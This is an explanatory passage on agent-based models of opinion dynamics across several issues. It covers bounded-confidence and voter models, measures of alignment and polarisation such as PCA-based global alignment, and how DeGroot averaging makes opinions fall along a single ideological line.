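# Opinion dynamics on several issues: how ideological dimensions and polarisation arise among interacting agents

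## Agent-based models of opinions on several issues

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people influence one another's views and what patterns this produces across a population. Two of these patterns are important in politics. The first is that opinions on separate issues tend to be correlated, which researchers call alignment or issue constraint. For example, people who favour legalising cannabis are more likely to oppose nuclear power, though neither view implies the other. When alignment is strong, a single combination of issues accounts for most of the variation in opinions. This combination is the ideological dimension, and its two ends are usually called "left" and "right". The second pattern is polarisation, a split of the population into two camps with opposed opinions.

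Surveys and voting records can reveal opinion alignment and polarisation, but how these patterns arise is harder to observe, since nobody can follow millions of conversations over decades. In *An agent-based model of multi-dimensional opinion dynamics and opinion alignment*, Schweighofer, Garcia and Schweitzer (2020) used a simulation to study which rules of personal influence would turn a population with unrelated opinions into an aligned and polarised one.

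### Agents and emergence

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many individuals, called agents. In opinion models, each agent represents a person and has a set of numbers for its opinions and a rule for changing them after meeting another agent. The modeller chooses the starting numbers and the rule, simulates a long series of meetings, and examines the resulting population. One run by Schweighofer and colleagues had 2,500 agents with opinions on 28 issues and lasted half a million steps.

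These agents are adaptive in a modest sense. An agent's opinion changes depending on whom it meets, and the new opinion then affects everyone it meets later, but the rule for updating opinions stays the same. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, by Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, goes further and also tests agents that become less open to others as they hear more opinions. *Opinion dynamics*, a broad review by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), uses "adaptive" for models in which agents drop and form social ties as their opinions change.

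A pattern is emergent if it arises from the agents' interactions, belongs to the population as a whole, and was not built into the model's starting opinions or rules. Alignment belongs to the population because it is a correlation across agents, and a single agent has only one opinion on each issue. If a modeller started with half the agents on the left of every issue and half on the right, and the simulation ended the same way, the alignment would not be emergent. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore draw the starting opinions at random, separately for each issue, and do not include a left–right axis in any of their rules.

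### The opinion vector

Suppose that the issues are legal cannabis, nuclear power and a wealth tax, and that opinions run from −1 (strong opposition) through 0 (neutrality) to +1 (strong support). An agent's opinion vector is the list of its opinions, one number per issue. Take two agents, Anna and Ben:

| | Cannabis | Nuclear power | Wealth tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Ben | +0.2 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

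The sign of each number shows which side a person takes on an issue, and its size shows how strongly. Anna strongly supports legal cannabis, while Ben barely supports it. Both oppose nuclear power, Ben more firmly. They take opposite sides on the wealth tax.

The two agents differ by 0.6 on every issue. On cannabis, this separates an enthusiast from a lukewarm supporter, but on the wealth tax it separates a supporter from an opponent. Under a proximity rule, agents count as similar when their vectors lie close together, so the three gaps have equal weight. A directional rule compares only where the vectors point, so the gaps count differently.

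At the start of a simulation, Schweighofer and colleagues draw each opinion independently from a bell curve centred on 0 and cut off at −1 and +1. Extreme opinions therefore exist from the beginning but are rarer than moderate ones, and an agent's initial view on cannabis is unrelated to its view on the wealth tax.

### One step of the simulation

In each step the program picks two agents at random, decides whether they interact, changes their opinions accordingly and adds some noise. Schweighofer and colleagues write this as

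oᵢ(t+1) = F[oᵢ(t), oⱼ(t)] · G[oᵢ(t), oⱼ(t)] + Z[oᵢ(t)]

where oᵢ(t) is the opinion vector of agent i at step t and j is the agent it meets. F is a gate, equal to 1 if the two interact and 0 if they do not. G gives the opinion vector that i holds after hearing j. Z is the noise, a random change that stands for everything apart from the meeting, such as a person's own reflection. Taken literally, the formula would erase the opinions of an agent whose gate is shut, since F = 0 leaves nothing but noise. Their equations for a single issue make the intention plain: without interaction the old opinion stays.

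All of the scheme's psychological assumptions are in F, G and Z, so a modeller can replace one of them, keep the other two, and see whether the population ends up differently.

Nearly all such models include homophily, the tendency to meet, or to be influenced by, people like oneself. Meeting and influence are different mechanisms. Anna may seldom meet people who disagree with her, or she may meet them daily and ignore them. With random pairing, as here, any two agents can meet, so homophily has to work through the gate, which stops unlike agents from influencing each other when they meet. Other models make similar agents more likely to meet, or let influence fade gradually with disagreement, whereas the gate cuts it off at a fixed point.

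### A meeting under a confidence bound

The simplest complete example has one issue. Deffuant, Weisbuch and their co-workers devised it around 2000, in a project on how European farmers come to adopt environmentally friendly practices. By convention opinions in this model run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the midpoint. Two agents influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a confidence bound, written ε. If they do, each moves towards the other:

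xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + ω · [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

and likewise for j. The number ω sets the speed, and ω = 0.5 takes both agents straight to the midpoint between them. There is no noise. Weisbuch and colleagues give several reasons why people might ignore distant views, among them lack of understanding, conflicting interests and social pressure. They also offer another reading, in which the bound measures how unsure a person is: someone certain of an opinion takes in only views very near it.

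Suppose the bound is 0.25 and the speed is 0.5, with Anna at 0.30 and Ben at 0.50. They differ by 0.20, which is within the bound, so both move to 0.40. Their average is 0.40 before and after the meeting. Every meeting preserves the pair's average in this way, whatever the speed, so the average opinion of the whole population never changes, as Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto point out in *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007).

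A third agent, Carla, starts at 0.70. She and Anna are too far apart to influence each other, but Ben is initially within reach of both. Once Ben has moved to 0.40, he and Carla differ by 0.30 and can no longer influence each other, so Anna and Ben agree and Carla is left out. If Ben had met Carla first, those two would have settled at 0.60 and Anna would have been left out. With a bound of 0.35, the third agent remains within reach whichever pair meets first, and repeated meetings bring all three towards 0.50.

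On the scale from −1 to +1 every difference is twice as large, so a bound of 0.25 here corresponds to 0.5 there.

### When the model gives consensus and when clusters

In a population of thousands, what happened to Carla happens to many agents. Agents near either end of the scale have neighbours on only one side, so they drift inwards. This crowds some stretches of opinion and thins out others, and the crowded stretches attract still more agents. Eventually the population forms clusters that each hold a single opinion and lie further apart than the bound. Weisbuch and colleagues remark that this was not obvious in advance, because at the start a chain of agents with intermediate views connects any two agents, however much they differ.

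The number of clusters depends mainly on the bound, ε. Schweighofer and colleagues report consensus at a bound of 0.5 and two groups with distant opinions at 0.2. Weisbuch and colleagues' rule of thumb is that the number of large clusters equals the integer part of 1/(2ε), which gives two for a bound of 0.2 and five for 0.1. Lorenz (2007), in *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, describes the sequence in more detail for opinions that start out evenly spread. One cluster forms at bounds of 0.5 and above. Just below 0.5, two very small clusters appear near the ends of the scale, and the large central cluster splits in two only when the bound falls to about 0.27.

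These small outliers explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Weisbuch and colleagues report a single cluster for any bound above about 0.3, whereas Fortunato, in *Universality of the Threshold for Complete Consensus for the Opinion Dynamics*, puts the threshold at 0.5. *Persuasion dynamics* explains that the lower figure refers to large clusters, while other researchers count any group, even one agent. Fortunato's threshold is for complete consensus, and just below 0.5 a single dissenter may be all that prevents it.

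Fortunato also gives a simple argument for the threshold of 0.5. Only opinions between 0 and ε can influence agents near 0, so these agents gather around the middle of that range, at ε/2. By symmetry, those near 1 gather around 1 − ε/2. The distance between the two groups is then 1 − ε, which is smaller than ε exactly when ε exceeds 0.5. The groups then merge at the centre, and since no opinion is more than 0.5 from the centre, the merged cluster eventually absorbs everyone. He found the same threshold on a square grid and on two kinds of random network, and a mathematical proof followed in 2007.

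A few agents with a wider bound can reduce the final number of clusters. When Weisbuch and colleagues put 8 agents with a bound of 0.4 among 192 with a bound of 0.2, two large clusters formed at first, as expected from the narrower bound. But the eight agents kept interacting with both clusters and slowly pulled them together until they merged.

### Why yes-or-no opinions cannot explain polarisation

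Many earlier models, especially those by physicists, give each agent a single opinion with two possible values. The best known is the voter model, in which a randomly chosen agent copies the opinion of a random neighbour at each step. Starnini and colleagues explain that this always ends in consensus in a finite population, because chance eventually makes one opinion unanimous and then nobody holds the other opinion for agents to copy. If every agent can meet every other and 60 per cent start with yes, the probability of ending with a unanimous yes is 60 per cent. Modellers can prevent consensus, for instance by adding stubborn agents on both sides who never change their minds.

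If agents can only answer yes or no to a single issue and both answers survive, the population must end up in two groups as far apart as the scale allows. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that such models reproduce polarisation only trivially, because it follows from the choice of scale. A modeller can tune the groups to any size, including an even split, but the model cannot explain how moderates disappear because it never had any. It also cannot explain how an ideological dimension arises, because a single issue gives one axis from the start and leaves no other issues to align with it.

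In the confidence-bound model, by contrast, the same rule can produce one, two or five clusters, and they need not lie at the extremes. Adding even a third option changes the possible outcomes. Starnini and colleagues describe a voter model with leftists, centrists and rightists in which the two outer groups ignore each other and change only through contact with the centre. The model ends either in consensus on one of the three positions or with the outer groups frozen in place after the centre has emptied during the run.

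With several yes-or-no questions instead of one, agents can hold many combinations of opinions, and opposed camps are only one possible outcome. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, simulated a model of this kind in which two agents influenced each other only if they disagreed on few enough subjects. When the threshold allowed many disagreements, the agents ended up with nearly uniform opinions. When it allowed few, they formed around 500 small clusters. Camps with opposite views on every subject did not appear, and the final opinion vectors were uncorrelated. Lanchier and Scarlatos (2014), in *Clustering and coexistence in the one-dimensional vectorial Deffuant model*, studied a similar process mathematically, with agents in a row who interact only with their immediate neighbours. They proved that the process changes from lasting fragmentation to growing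 agreement at a critical threshold.

Alignment can be studied once a model includes several issues, and early work concluded that a limit on disagreement does not produce it. Graded opinions also represent strength, which distinguishes a population of moderates from one of extremists. Schweighofer and colleagues need both several issues and graded opinions. Yes-or-no opinions are adequate for other purposes, such as modelling a referendum or a market where people see what others buy but don't learn how much they like it.

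### What a simulation can establish

Alignment and polarisation serve in this work as "stylised facts", the economist Nicholas Kaldor's term for broad tendencies stripped of individual detail. If a model starts without them and ends with them, its rules are sufficient to produce them, which Schweighofer and colleagues call a generative explanation. If a rule leaves opinions unaligned in run after run, it is not sufficient by itself, at least for the settings tried. Schweighofer and colleagues also hope to learn which mechanisms are necessary, but simulations cannot establish this. If a model loses the pattern when repulsion is removed, that model needs repulsion, though another model might reach the same pattern without it.

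A successful run does not prove that the mechanism operates in real societies, because different rules can produce the same population, and even the same change of opinion in a single conversation. Starnini and colleagues give the example of a person with a mildly negative opinion of −0.4 who hears a positive message and moves to −0.2. She may have moved towards the speaker, as under a confidence bound, or any positive message may push her upwards, whatever her current opinion. If she instead hears a speaker at −0.1 and moves to −0.5, she may have moved away from the speaker (repulsion), or any negative message may push her further down.

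We need evidence about individuals to tell such rules apart. Schweighofer and colleagues therefore base their rules on psychology, chiefly the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people find contradictions among their beliefs unpleasant and try to remove them. This gives the rules some support apart from the result they produce. It does not settle every case, because experiments have given conflicting results on whether people shift their opinions away from those of people they oppose.

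## Alignment, polarisation and the ideological dimension

At the end of a simulation, the modeller has one opinion vector per agent and must decide whether the population has become aligned, polarised, both or neither. With 2,500 agents and 28 issues, these vectors contain 70,000 numbers, so researchers summarise them with a few measures. Some of these measures give the same score to populations that differ in important ways.

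### Four small populations

In this example, four agents have opinions on two issues, legal cannabis and a wealth tax. Each agent can also stand for a quarter of a large population. In the table below, "spread" is the standard deviation of opinions on an issue, averaged over the two issues.

| Population | Opinions (cannabis, wealth tax) | Spread | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | all four at (+0.5, +0.5) | 0 | undefined |
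| Four corners | (+1, +1), (+1, −1), (−1, +1), (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Mild camps | two at (+0.1, +0.1), two at (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Extreme camps | two at (+1, +1), two at (−1, −1) | 1 | 1 |

Alignment and extremity can vary separately. In the four-corner population, every opinion is at an end of the scale, but an agent's view on cannabis doesn't predict its view on the wealth tax. Nobody in the mild camps feels strongly about either issue, yet an agent's view on one can be predicted exactly from its view on the other. Under consensus, opinions don't vary, so the correlation between the two issues is undefined.

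The extreme camps are an example of hyperpolarisation, which *A Weighted Balance Model of Opinion Hyperpolarization* (Schweighofer, Schweitzer and Garcia, 2020) defines as extreme opinions together with issue constraint. It is greatest when a population is split into two equal halves whose members agree among themselves and oppose the other half on every issue. The paper calls the four-corner pattern fragmentation. In that pattern, two agents who both support legal cannabis are as likely to be opponents as allies on the wealth tax, which makes lasting alliances difficult. *Raising the Spectrum of Polarization* (Schweighofer and Garcia, 2024) likewise argues that polarisation requires issues to line up along one spectrum. In simulations, the model in *Ideological polarization in static networks* (2025) can reach either pattern with the same parameter settings.

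Other researchers use the words differently. Starnini and colleagues call a population that fills all the corners "multipolarised", and Bramson, Grim and colleagues, in *Understanding Polarization*, distinguish nine phenomena called polarisation. For a single issue, scholars agree that polarisation is lowest in a consensus, wherever on the scale it lies, and highest when two equal camps sit at opposite ends. They don't agree on how to rank the cases in between. One common measure is the standard deviation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Evenly spread opinions then score about 0.58, which Starnini and colleagues suggest as a dividing line between consensus and polarisation. The mild camps score only 0.1, although they are on opposite sides of both issues.

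Schweighofer and colleagues also propose a single number for hyperpolarisation, H. They square the distance between every two agents' opinion vectors, add up the results and rescale the sum to run from 0 to 1. The distance can be Manhattan, which adds up the gaps issue by issue, or Euclidean (straight-line), but only the Manhattan version of H responds to alignment. It is 1 for the extreme camps and 0.75 for the four corners. The Euclidean version is 1 for both populations because it equals the average variance of the issues, which does not depend on the correlation between them. Even the Manhattan version is about 0.52 for a large population of extremists with unrelated opinions on 28 issues.

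### How principal component analysis finds the main axis

Imagine each agent as a dot on a graph, with opinion on cannabis along the horizontal axis and opinion on the wealth tax along the vertical. The extreme camps occupy two opposite corners, so an agent's position along one diagonal line says everything about its opinions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the line that comes closest to doing this, for any number of issues:

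1. Subtract the population's average opinion on each issue from every agent's opinion. This removes whatever everyone shares and leaves the disagreements.
2. Calculate the variance of each issue and the covariance of each pair of issues. The covariance is positive if agents above the average on one issue tend to be above it on the other, and negative if they tend to be below it.
3. Find the direction along which the dots vary most. This is the first principal component. In mathematical terms, it is the eigenvector of the covariance matrix with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁, and λ₁ is the variance along it.
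4. Find the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance, and continue until there are as many components as issues.

The first component is the ideological dimension, a weighted combination of all the issues. The weights show how much each issue contributes. The same procedure works on a questionnaire with numerical answers. *An introduction to random matrix theory* (2017) suggests using it to count the groups of like-minded voters in a society, then comparing that count with the number of parties.

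Global alignment, A, is the share of all variation that lies along the first component:

A = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_M)

Schweighofer and colleagues write A as λ₁, but the limits they give for it, 1/M and 1, hold only if λ₁ is divided by the total variance. For the extreme camps, each issue has a variance of 1 and the total variance of 2 lies entirely along the diagonal, so A = 1. For the four corners, the variance is 1 in every direction, so A = 0.5, the lowest possible value for two issues.

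### What a value of A means

A is easier to interpret after translation into an ordinary correlation. Suppose that all M issues have the same variance v and that every pair has the same correlation r, which is zero or positive. The main axis then gives every issue equal weight, and the variance along it is v[1 + (M − 1)r]. The 1 comes from an issue's own variance and the rest from its correlations with the M − 1 others. The total variance is Mv, so

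A = [1 + (M − 1)r] / M

With two issues, A equals (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between them, and runs from 0.5 to 1. With 28 issues it runs from about 0.04 to 1. An A of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 with two issues, but to (0.6 × 28 − 1)/27, or about 0.59, with 28. Comparing values of A across models or surveys with different numbers of issues is misleading unless they are first converted to correlations.

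Some pairs of issues are negatively correlated, such as support for legal cannabis and support for nuclear power. The sign depends on how the questions are worded. If the question asked about opposition to nuclear power, the correlation would be positive, and A would stay the same.

### Comparing agents in pairs

A describes the whole population but does not show whether it contains two camps. For that, Schweighofer and colleagues compare the directions of two agents' opinion vectors. If Δφ is the angle between the vectors of agents i and j, measured in radians, their pairwise directional similarity is

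Dᵢⱼ = 1 − Δφᵢⱼ/π

The similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 0 if they point in opposite directions. Anna and Ben agree on two issues out of three. The angle between their vectors is about 67 degrees, so their similarity is 0.63.

In a consensus with a clear direction, a histogram of D for all pairs of agents has nearly all pairs close to 1. Two equal and opposed camps produce two peaks, with half the pairs near 1 and half near 0. When opinions are unrelated, the histogram is almost flat with two issues. With 28 issues it has a narrow peak at 0.5, because any two agents agree on roughly half the issues and disagree on the rest, and most of the angles between agents' opinions are within about 11 degrees of a right angle.

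The standard deviation of D, written σ_D, summarises the shape of its distribution. It is 0.5 for two equal, opposed camps and about 0.06 for unrelated opinions on 28 issues. A low σ_D with an average D near 0.5 indicates disorder by Schweighofer and colleagues' own definition of D, although they call it consensus. Agents who share a direction have a similarity near 1, so consensus gives a low σ_D with an average near 1.

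Because D ignores the strength of opinions, it is unreliable when everyone is nearly neutral. Such agents hold almost identical opinions, but their vectors can point in any direction because of tiny random differences. Measures based on distance avoid this problem; *SimPol* (2026), for example, uses the variance of pairwise distances between opinions.

An individual agent's alignment depends on the angle ψ between its opinion vector and the main axis:

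aᵢ = |2ψᵢ/π − 1|

The result is 1 for an agent whose vector lies along the axis, in either direction, and 0 for an agent whose vector is at right angles to it. If the main axis gives equal weight to supporting cannabis, opposing nuclear power and supporting a wealth tax, Anna's alignment is 0.65 and Ben's is 0.26. Ben's is lower mainly because he opposes the wealth tax.

Global alignment can differ greatly from the average of these individual values. Suppose every agent supports legal cannabis at +1, while half are at +0.1 on the wealth tax and half at −0.1. Opinions vary only on the wealth tax, so A = 1. But every agent's opinion vector points almost entirely along the cannabis axis, and each agent's individual alignment is only about 0.06.

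### Where the measures mislead

A also equals 1 for the mild camps, whose members barely disagree, because it is a share and does not depend on the total amount of variation. Nor does it require two camps. If agents are spread evenly along a diagonal from one corner to the other, A is still 1, though many of them are moderates. *Democracy and polarization in the National Assembly of the Republic of Korea* (2021), a study of South Korean legislators, therefore adds a separate test for two peaks along the main axis. Its bimodality coefficient, (skewness² + 1)/kurtosis, is 1/3 for a bell curve, about 0.56 for an even spread, and 1 for two equal camps with nobody between them. This coefficient also ignores scale, so the mild camps score 1 and a measure of spread is still needed.

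A can be high even when the issues are unrelated. If opinions on the wealth tax in the four-corners example shrink from ±1 to ±0.1, the correlation is still 0, but cannabis now accounts for 99 per cent of the variance and A rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Rescaling every issue to the same variance before running PCA brings A back to 0.5. This step makes little difference when the issues start with equal variances and keep them, but survey questions often differ widely in how much they divide people.

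PCA produces a main axis for any data in which people differ, so finding one doesn't show that their answers are correlated. Even when answers to M questions are unrelated, chance makes the first component's share of the variance larger than 1/M. If 100 people gave unrelated answers to 28 questions, it would account for about 8 per cent of the variance, compared with 3.6 per cent in an infinitely large sample. Shuffling the answers to each question separately among the respondents destroys any real correlation, so the first component of the shuffled data shows how much variance to expect from chance. The clustering method that Young, Ackland and colleagues use in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* divides respondents into however many groups the analyst requests, so finding groups is no more informative than finding an axis.

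An axis may also have a recognisable theme but explain little of the variation in opinions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of language-processing researchers, found that the main division was over whether the field should prioritise large-scale models. This component accounted for only 11.7 per cent of the variance, and it took 34 components to reach 80 per cent. The largest axis also does not have to be left–right. In *The rise of populism and the reconfiguration of the German political space* (2021), the first component of party positions usually matched a standard left–right index closely, but a different component matched it better in the 1990 and 2013 elections.

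A low correlation can be misleading too. The four corners could consist of two groups, one in which supporters of legal cannabis favour a wealth tax and another in which they oppose it. Each group is perfectly aligned, but their correlations cancel out. Real populations may contain such mixtures. *Finding patterns of meaning* (2024) re-examines a 2004 survey of Americans in which earlier researchers had found three ways of bundling political opinions, only one of them the usual liberal–conservative axis. Correlations between pairs of issues may also miss how larger sets of issues fit together, so *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes* (Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues, 2024) measures alignment across several issues at once.

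Survey data, unlike simulations, also contain random errors because people misread questions or answer carelessly, and these errors weaken correlations. The reliability of a scale is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people. The observed correlation between two scales is the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *What Societies Are Polarized About*, report reliabilities of 0.70 for a scale of social attitudes and 0.74 for one of economic attitudes. At those levels, a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as 0.36. Similarly, with 28 issues and a reliability of 0.7 on each, a true value of 0.60 for A would appear as 0.43.

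Measurement error cannot explain every weak correlation, however. Across 96 countries, Ibrahim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.01 between social and economic positions, and a correction of this size would leave the median close to zero. The United States had the highest value, 0.54. Some errors also create correlations, as when respondents agree with almost any statement whatever their actual views.

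### Party, hostility and elites

Partisan sorting is the match between people's opinions and the party they support. Suppose the members of the extreme camps choose between two parties by tossing a coin. Their opinions are perfectly aligned, but on average party does not predict opinion. If everyone then moves to the party that shares their views, sorting becomes complete even though no one has changed their opinions. Sorting can also increase when people adopt their party's views. Kwon and Martin describe how American politicians began to send clearer and more hostile partisan signals, while citizens increasingly adopted whole sets of attitudes. Party loyalty can also follow a division unrelated to the opinions in a survey. In Lebanon, Ibrahim and colleagues found that the Sunni–Shia divide predicted almost perfectly which party people felt closest to, but explained less than 1 per cent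 of the variation in their commitment to democracy.

Affective polarisation is warmth towards one's own side and dislike of the other. Opinion vectors alone cannot reveal it, because opposing camps with mild opinions might detest each other, while members of opposing extreme camps might be friends. Hostility need not follow the main axis either. In *Unpacking polarization*, Fraxanet, Pellert and colleagues (2024) measured antagonism and alignment separately in online interactions and found that COVID-19 provoked conflict that did not strictly follow the usual dividing lines. Affective polarisation also differs from affective involvement, which appears in several of the models and represents how strongly an agent feels about politics, whatever it thinks of its opponents.

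Elite polarisation concerns politicians, activists and prominent journalists, whereas the agents in most opinion models represent the general public. Polarisation can differ considerably between the two groups. *Anatomy of Elite and Mass Polarization in Social Networks* (2024) therefore calculates alignment separately for the core and the periphery of each online camp, using a score from 0 to 1 for how well a user's side on one topic predicts their side on another. Ibrahim and colleagues compared publics with parties in 121 countries and found that in 45 per cent of the countries the same subject most divided both the public and the parties, about twice the rate expected by chance. On attitudes to elites, however, countries whose citizens disagreed most tended to have parties that differed least.

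## Influence between agents who are close

A proximity rule extends the confidence-bound model to several issues by applying the bound to the distance between agents' whole opinion vectors. The rule comes from voting theory, where it means that people support the candidate whose positions are closest to their own. Schweighofer and colleagues tried it first, to see whether closeness alone could align opinions that started out unrelated.

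### The rule on two issues

With two issues, an opinion vector is a point in a square whose sides run from −1 to +1. The distance between agents i and j is the length of the straight line between their points:

dᵢⱼ = √[(gap on issue 1)² + (gap on issue 2)²]

With two issues, the longest possible distance, between opposite corners, is 2√2, or about 2.83. Dividing the distance between two agents by this maximum gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1. With M issues, the divisor is 2√M. If the normalised distance is below the confidence bound ε, both agents move to the midpoint between them on each issue, and the model adds a small random change to each opinion.

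On cannabis and the wealth tax alone, Anna is at (+0.8, +0.2) and Ben at (+0.2, −0.4). Their distance is about 0.85, or 0.30 after normalisation. Under a bound of 0.5, they both move to (+0.5, −0.1), apart from the noise. Under a bound of 0.25, they have no effect on each other.

The paper gives the condition as a normalised distance below 2ε, but the program cannot have used that threshold. At ε = 0.5, every pair would interact. At ε = 0.25, agents would interact up to a distance of 0.5, yet the final population in that run contains separate clusters only about 0.3 apart. A threshold of ε fits the results. The factor of 2 applies to raw differences on a scale from −1 to +1, and normalising already removes it.

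Schweighofer and colleagues explain the bound by suggesting that people who avoid their opponents also avoid the discomfort of being contradicted. They mention online filter bubbles as a possible case, but cite evidence that social media users see a more varied range of news. The bound is therefore better read as people's own selectivity than as the effect of an algorithm.

### Ten thousand agents

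Schweighofer and colleagues ran this model with 10,000 agents and two issues. With a bound of 0.5, the agents had reached consensus at the neutral point (0, 0) after 60,000 meetings, or only about 12 per agent. With a bound of 0.25, most agents had again gathered at the centre after 210,000 meetings, but a few remained in small clusters near the edge. These outliers were so few that they barely showed in a histogram of the distances between all pairs of agents.

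Both results resemble those of the one-issue model. The centre of the square is at a normalised distance of 0.5 from each corner, so at that bound a central cluster can reach everyone. Because distances are normalised by the diagonal, a bound of 0.25 lets two agents who agree on one issue interact even if they differ by 0.71 on the other. This corresponds to a one-issue bound of about 0.35 on the scale from 0 to 1. At that value, the one-issue model also gives a large central cluster and a few outliers, whereas at 0.25 it normally gives two large clusters. Starting opinions concentrated around the centre also favour a large central cluster.

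Noise matters too. If it is strong enough, random changes carry outlying agents back within reach of the centre, and the small clusters dissolve.

Neither run produced an ideological dimension. In the run that reached consensus, almost no variation remained for an axis to describe, and in the other, nearly all agents held the same opinions on both issues. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that the proximity rule does not align opinions, but they tested it on only two issues and at two bounds.

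A confidence bound can still preserve an aligned split that something else has created. With a bound of 0.8 and no noise, agents at neighbouring corners of the four-corner population can influence each other, because they disagree on only one issue and are 0.71 apart, and the pattern collapses inwards. In the extreme camps, opponents disagree on both issues and are 1 apart, so nobody moves. Schweighofer and colleagues similarly argue that people with extreme political views can often still talk because they are close on some other subject, and that alignment removes these points of contact.

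### Averaging on a fixed network

An older result appears to contradict all this. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) showed that people who only average their opinions with their contacts' opinions end up disagreeing along a single "left-right" spectrum, however many issues they discuss.

In their model, which has no confidence bound, each agent has fixed contacts in a social network and gives each of them a fixed weight, usually keeping some weight for its own opinion. The weights add up to 1. In every round, all agents replace their opinions with the weighted average of their own and their contacts' opinions from the round before. Opinion researchers call this the DeGroot model, after a 1974 paper.

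DeMarzo and colleagues interpret the averaging as a mistake, which they call persuasion bias. Suppose Ben hears from Anna that a wealth tax would drive out investment, and then hears the same from Carla, who got it from Anna. Ben should count this information once, but an agent with persuasion bias treats the repetition as fresh evidence. As a result, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate.

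Starnini and colleagues state the standard result that a population eventually reaches consensus if every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. There are exceptions, such as two agents who give each other all the weight and swap opinions forever, but these are ruled out if at least one agent gives some weight to its own view. Disagreement along a single axis can therefore only be a stage on the way to consensus. In *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Uni-Dimensional Opinions*, the working-paper version, Zwiebel, Vayanos and DeMarzo (2001) write that opinions generally converge first to a line and then to a point.

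### Where the line comes from

Write the weights as a matrix W, with one row for each agent, and let x(t) be the list of all agents' opinions on one issue after t rounds. Each round multiplies the list by W, so

x(t) = Wᵗ x(0)

An eigenvector of W is a pattern of opinions across the agents that a round of averaging only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Averaging changes nothing when everyone holds the same opinion, so the uniform pattern v₁ has eigenvalue λ₁ = 1. The other eigenvectors describe disagreement, and their eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude if the population is heading for consensus.

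When W has a full set of eigenvectors, as it does whenever influence is mutual and equal, any starting opinions on issue k are a mixture of these patterns:

xₖ(t) = c₁ₖ v₁ + c₂ₖ λ₂ᵗ v₂ + c₃ₖ λ₃ᵗ v₃ + …

The coefficients c depend on the issue, because people begin with different opinions on cannabis and on the wealth tax. The patterns and eigenvalues depend only on who listens to whom, so they are the same for every issue. If λ₂ is larger in size than the eigenvalues after it, the term with v₂ outlasts the other disagreements. After enough rounds, agent i's opinion on issue k is approximately

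consensus on issue k + λ₂ᵗ · v₂(i) · c₂ₖ

where v₂(i) is agent i's entry in the second eigenvector. Now read this across the issues for one agent. Its opinion vector equals the consensus point plus a multiple of the list (c₂₁, c₂₂, …, c₂ₘ), where m is the number of issues. That list is the same for everybody, and only the multiple differs from agent to agent. All the opinion vectors therefore lie on one straight line through the consensus point. The second eigenvector gives each agent's place on the line, and the starting opinions give its direction.

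### Three agents in a chain

Suppose that Anna talks to Ben and Ben talks to Carla, but Anna and Carla never speak. Anna and Carla each give 0.7 of the weight to their own opinion and 0.3 to Ben's. Ben gives 0.4 to his own and 0.3 to each of theirs:

| | Anna's opinion | Ben's opinion | Carla's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight given by Anna | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Weight given by Ben | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
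| Weight given by Carla | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

One round leaves the eigenvector (1, 1, 1) unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. The eigenvector (1, 0, −1), in which Anna and Carla disagree and Ben stands between them, becomes (0.7, 0, −0.7), so its eigenvalue is 0.7. The eigenvector (1, −2, 1), in which Ben disagrees with both of the others, becomes (0.1, −0.2, 0.1), so its eigenvalue is 0.1. One round therefore removes 90 per cent of Ben's disagreement with his two neighbours, but only 30 per cent of the disagreement between Anna and Carla.

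In this example, the agents start with new opinions on cannabis and the wealth tax, chosen so that the two issues are uncorrelated. The table shows their opinions over ten rounds, with spread measured as before.

| Round | Anna | Ben | Carla | Correlation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (+0.60, +0.60) | (+0.60, −0.60) | (−0.60, 0.00) | 0 | 0.53 |
| 1 | (+0.60, +0.24) | (+0.24, −0.06) | (−0.24, −0.18) | 0.95 | 0.26 |
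| 2 | (+0.49, +0.15) | (+0.20, −0.01) | (−0.10, −0.14) | 0.999 | 0.18 |
| 5 | (+0.30, +0.05) | (+0.20, 0.00) | (+0.10, −0.05) | 1.000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | (+0.22, +0.01) | (+0.20, 0.00) | (+0.18, −0.01) | 1.000 | 0.01 |

A single round raises the correlation from 0 to 0.95 and global alignment, A, from 0.57 to 0.98. The agents then lie very close to a line through the consensus point (+0.2, 0). Along this line, a difference of 0.2 on cannabis corresponds to a difference of 0.1 on the wealth tax.

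Support for one issue goes with support for the other because of who sits at the ends of the chain, not because of any link between the issues themselves. Anna and Carla are at the ends, so their disagreement lasts, and Anna started out more favourable than Carla on both issues. If Anna sits in the middle instead, with Ben and Carla at the ends and the same starting opinions, the correlation approaches −1, because Ben began more favourable than Carla on cannabis and less favourable on the wealth tax. If Carla sits in the middle, the lasting disagreement is only about the wealth tax, since Anna and Ben began with the same view on cannabis.

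### Why equal mixing selects no axis

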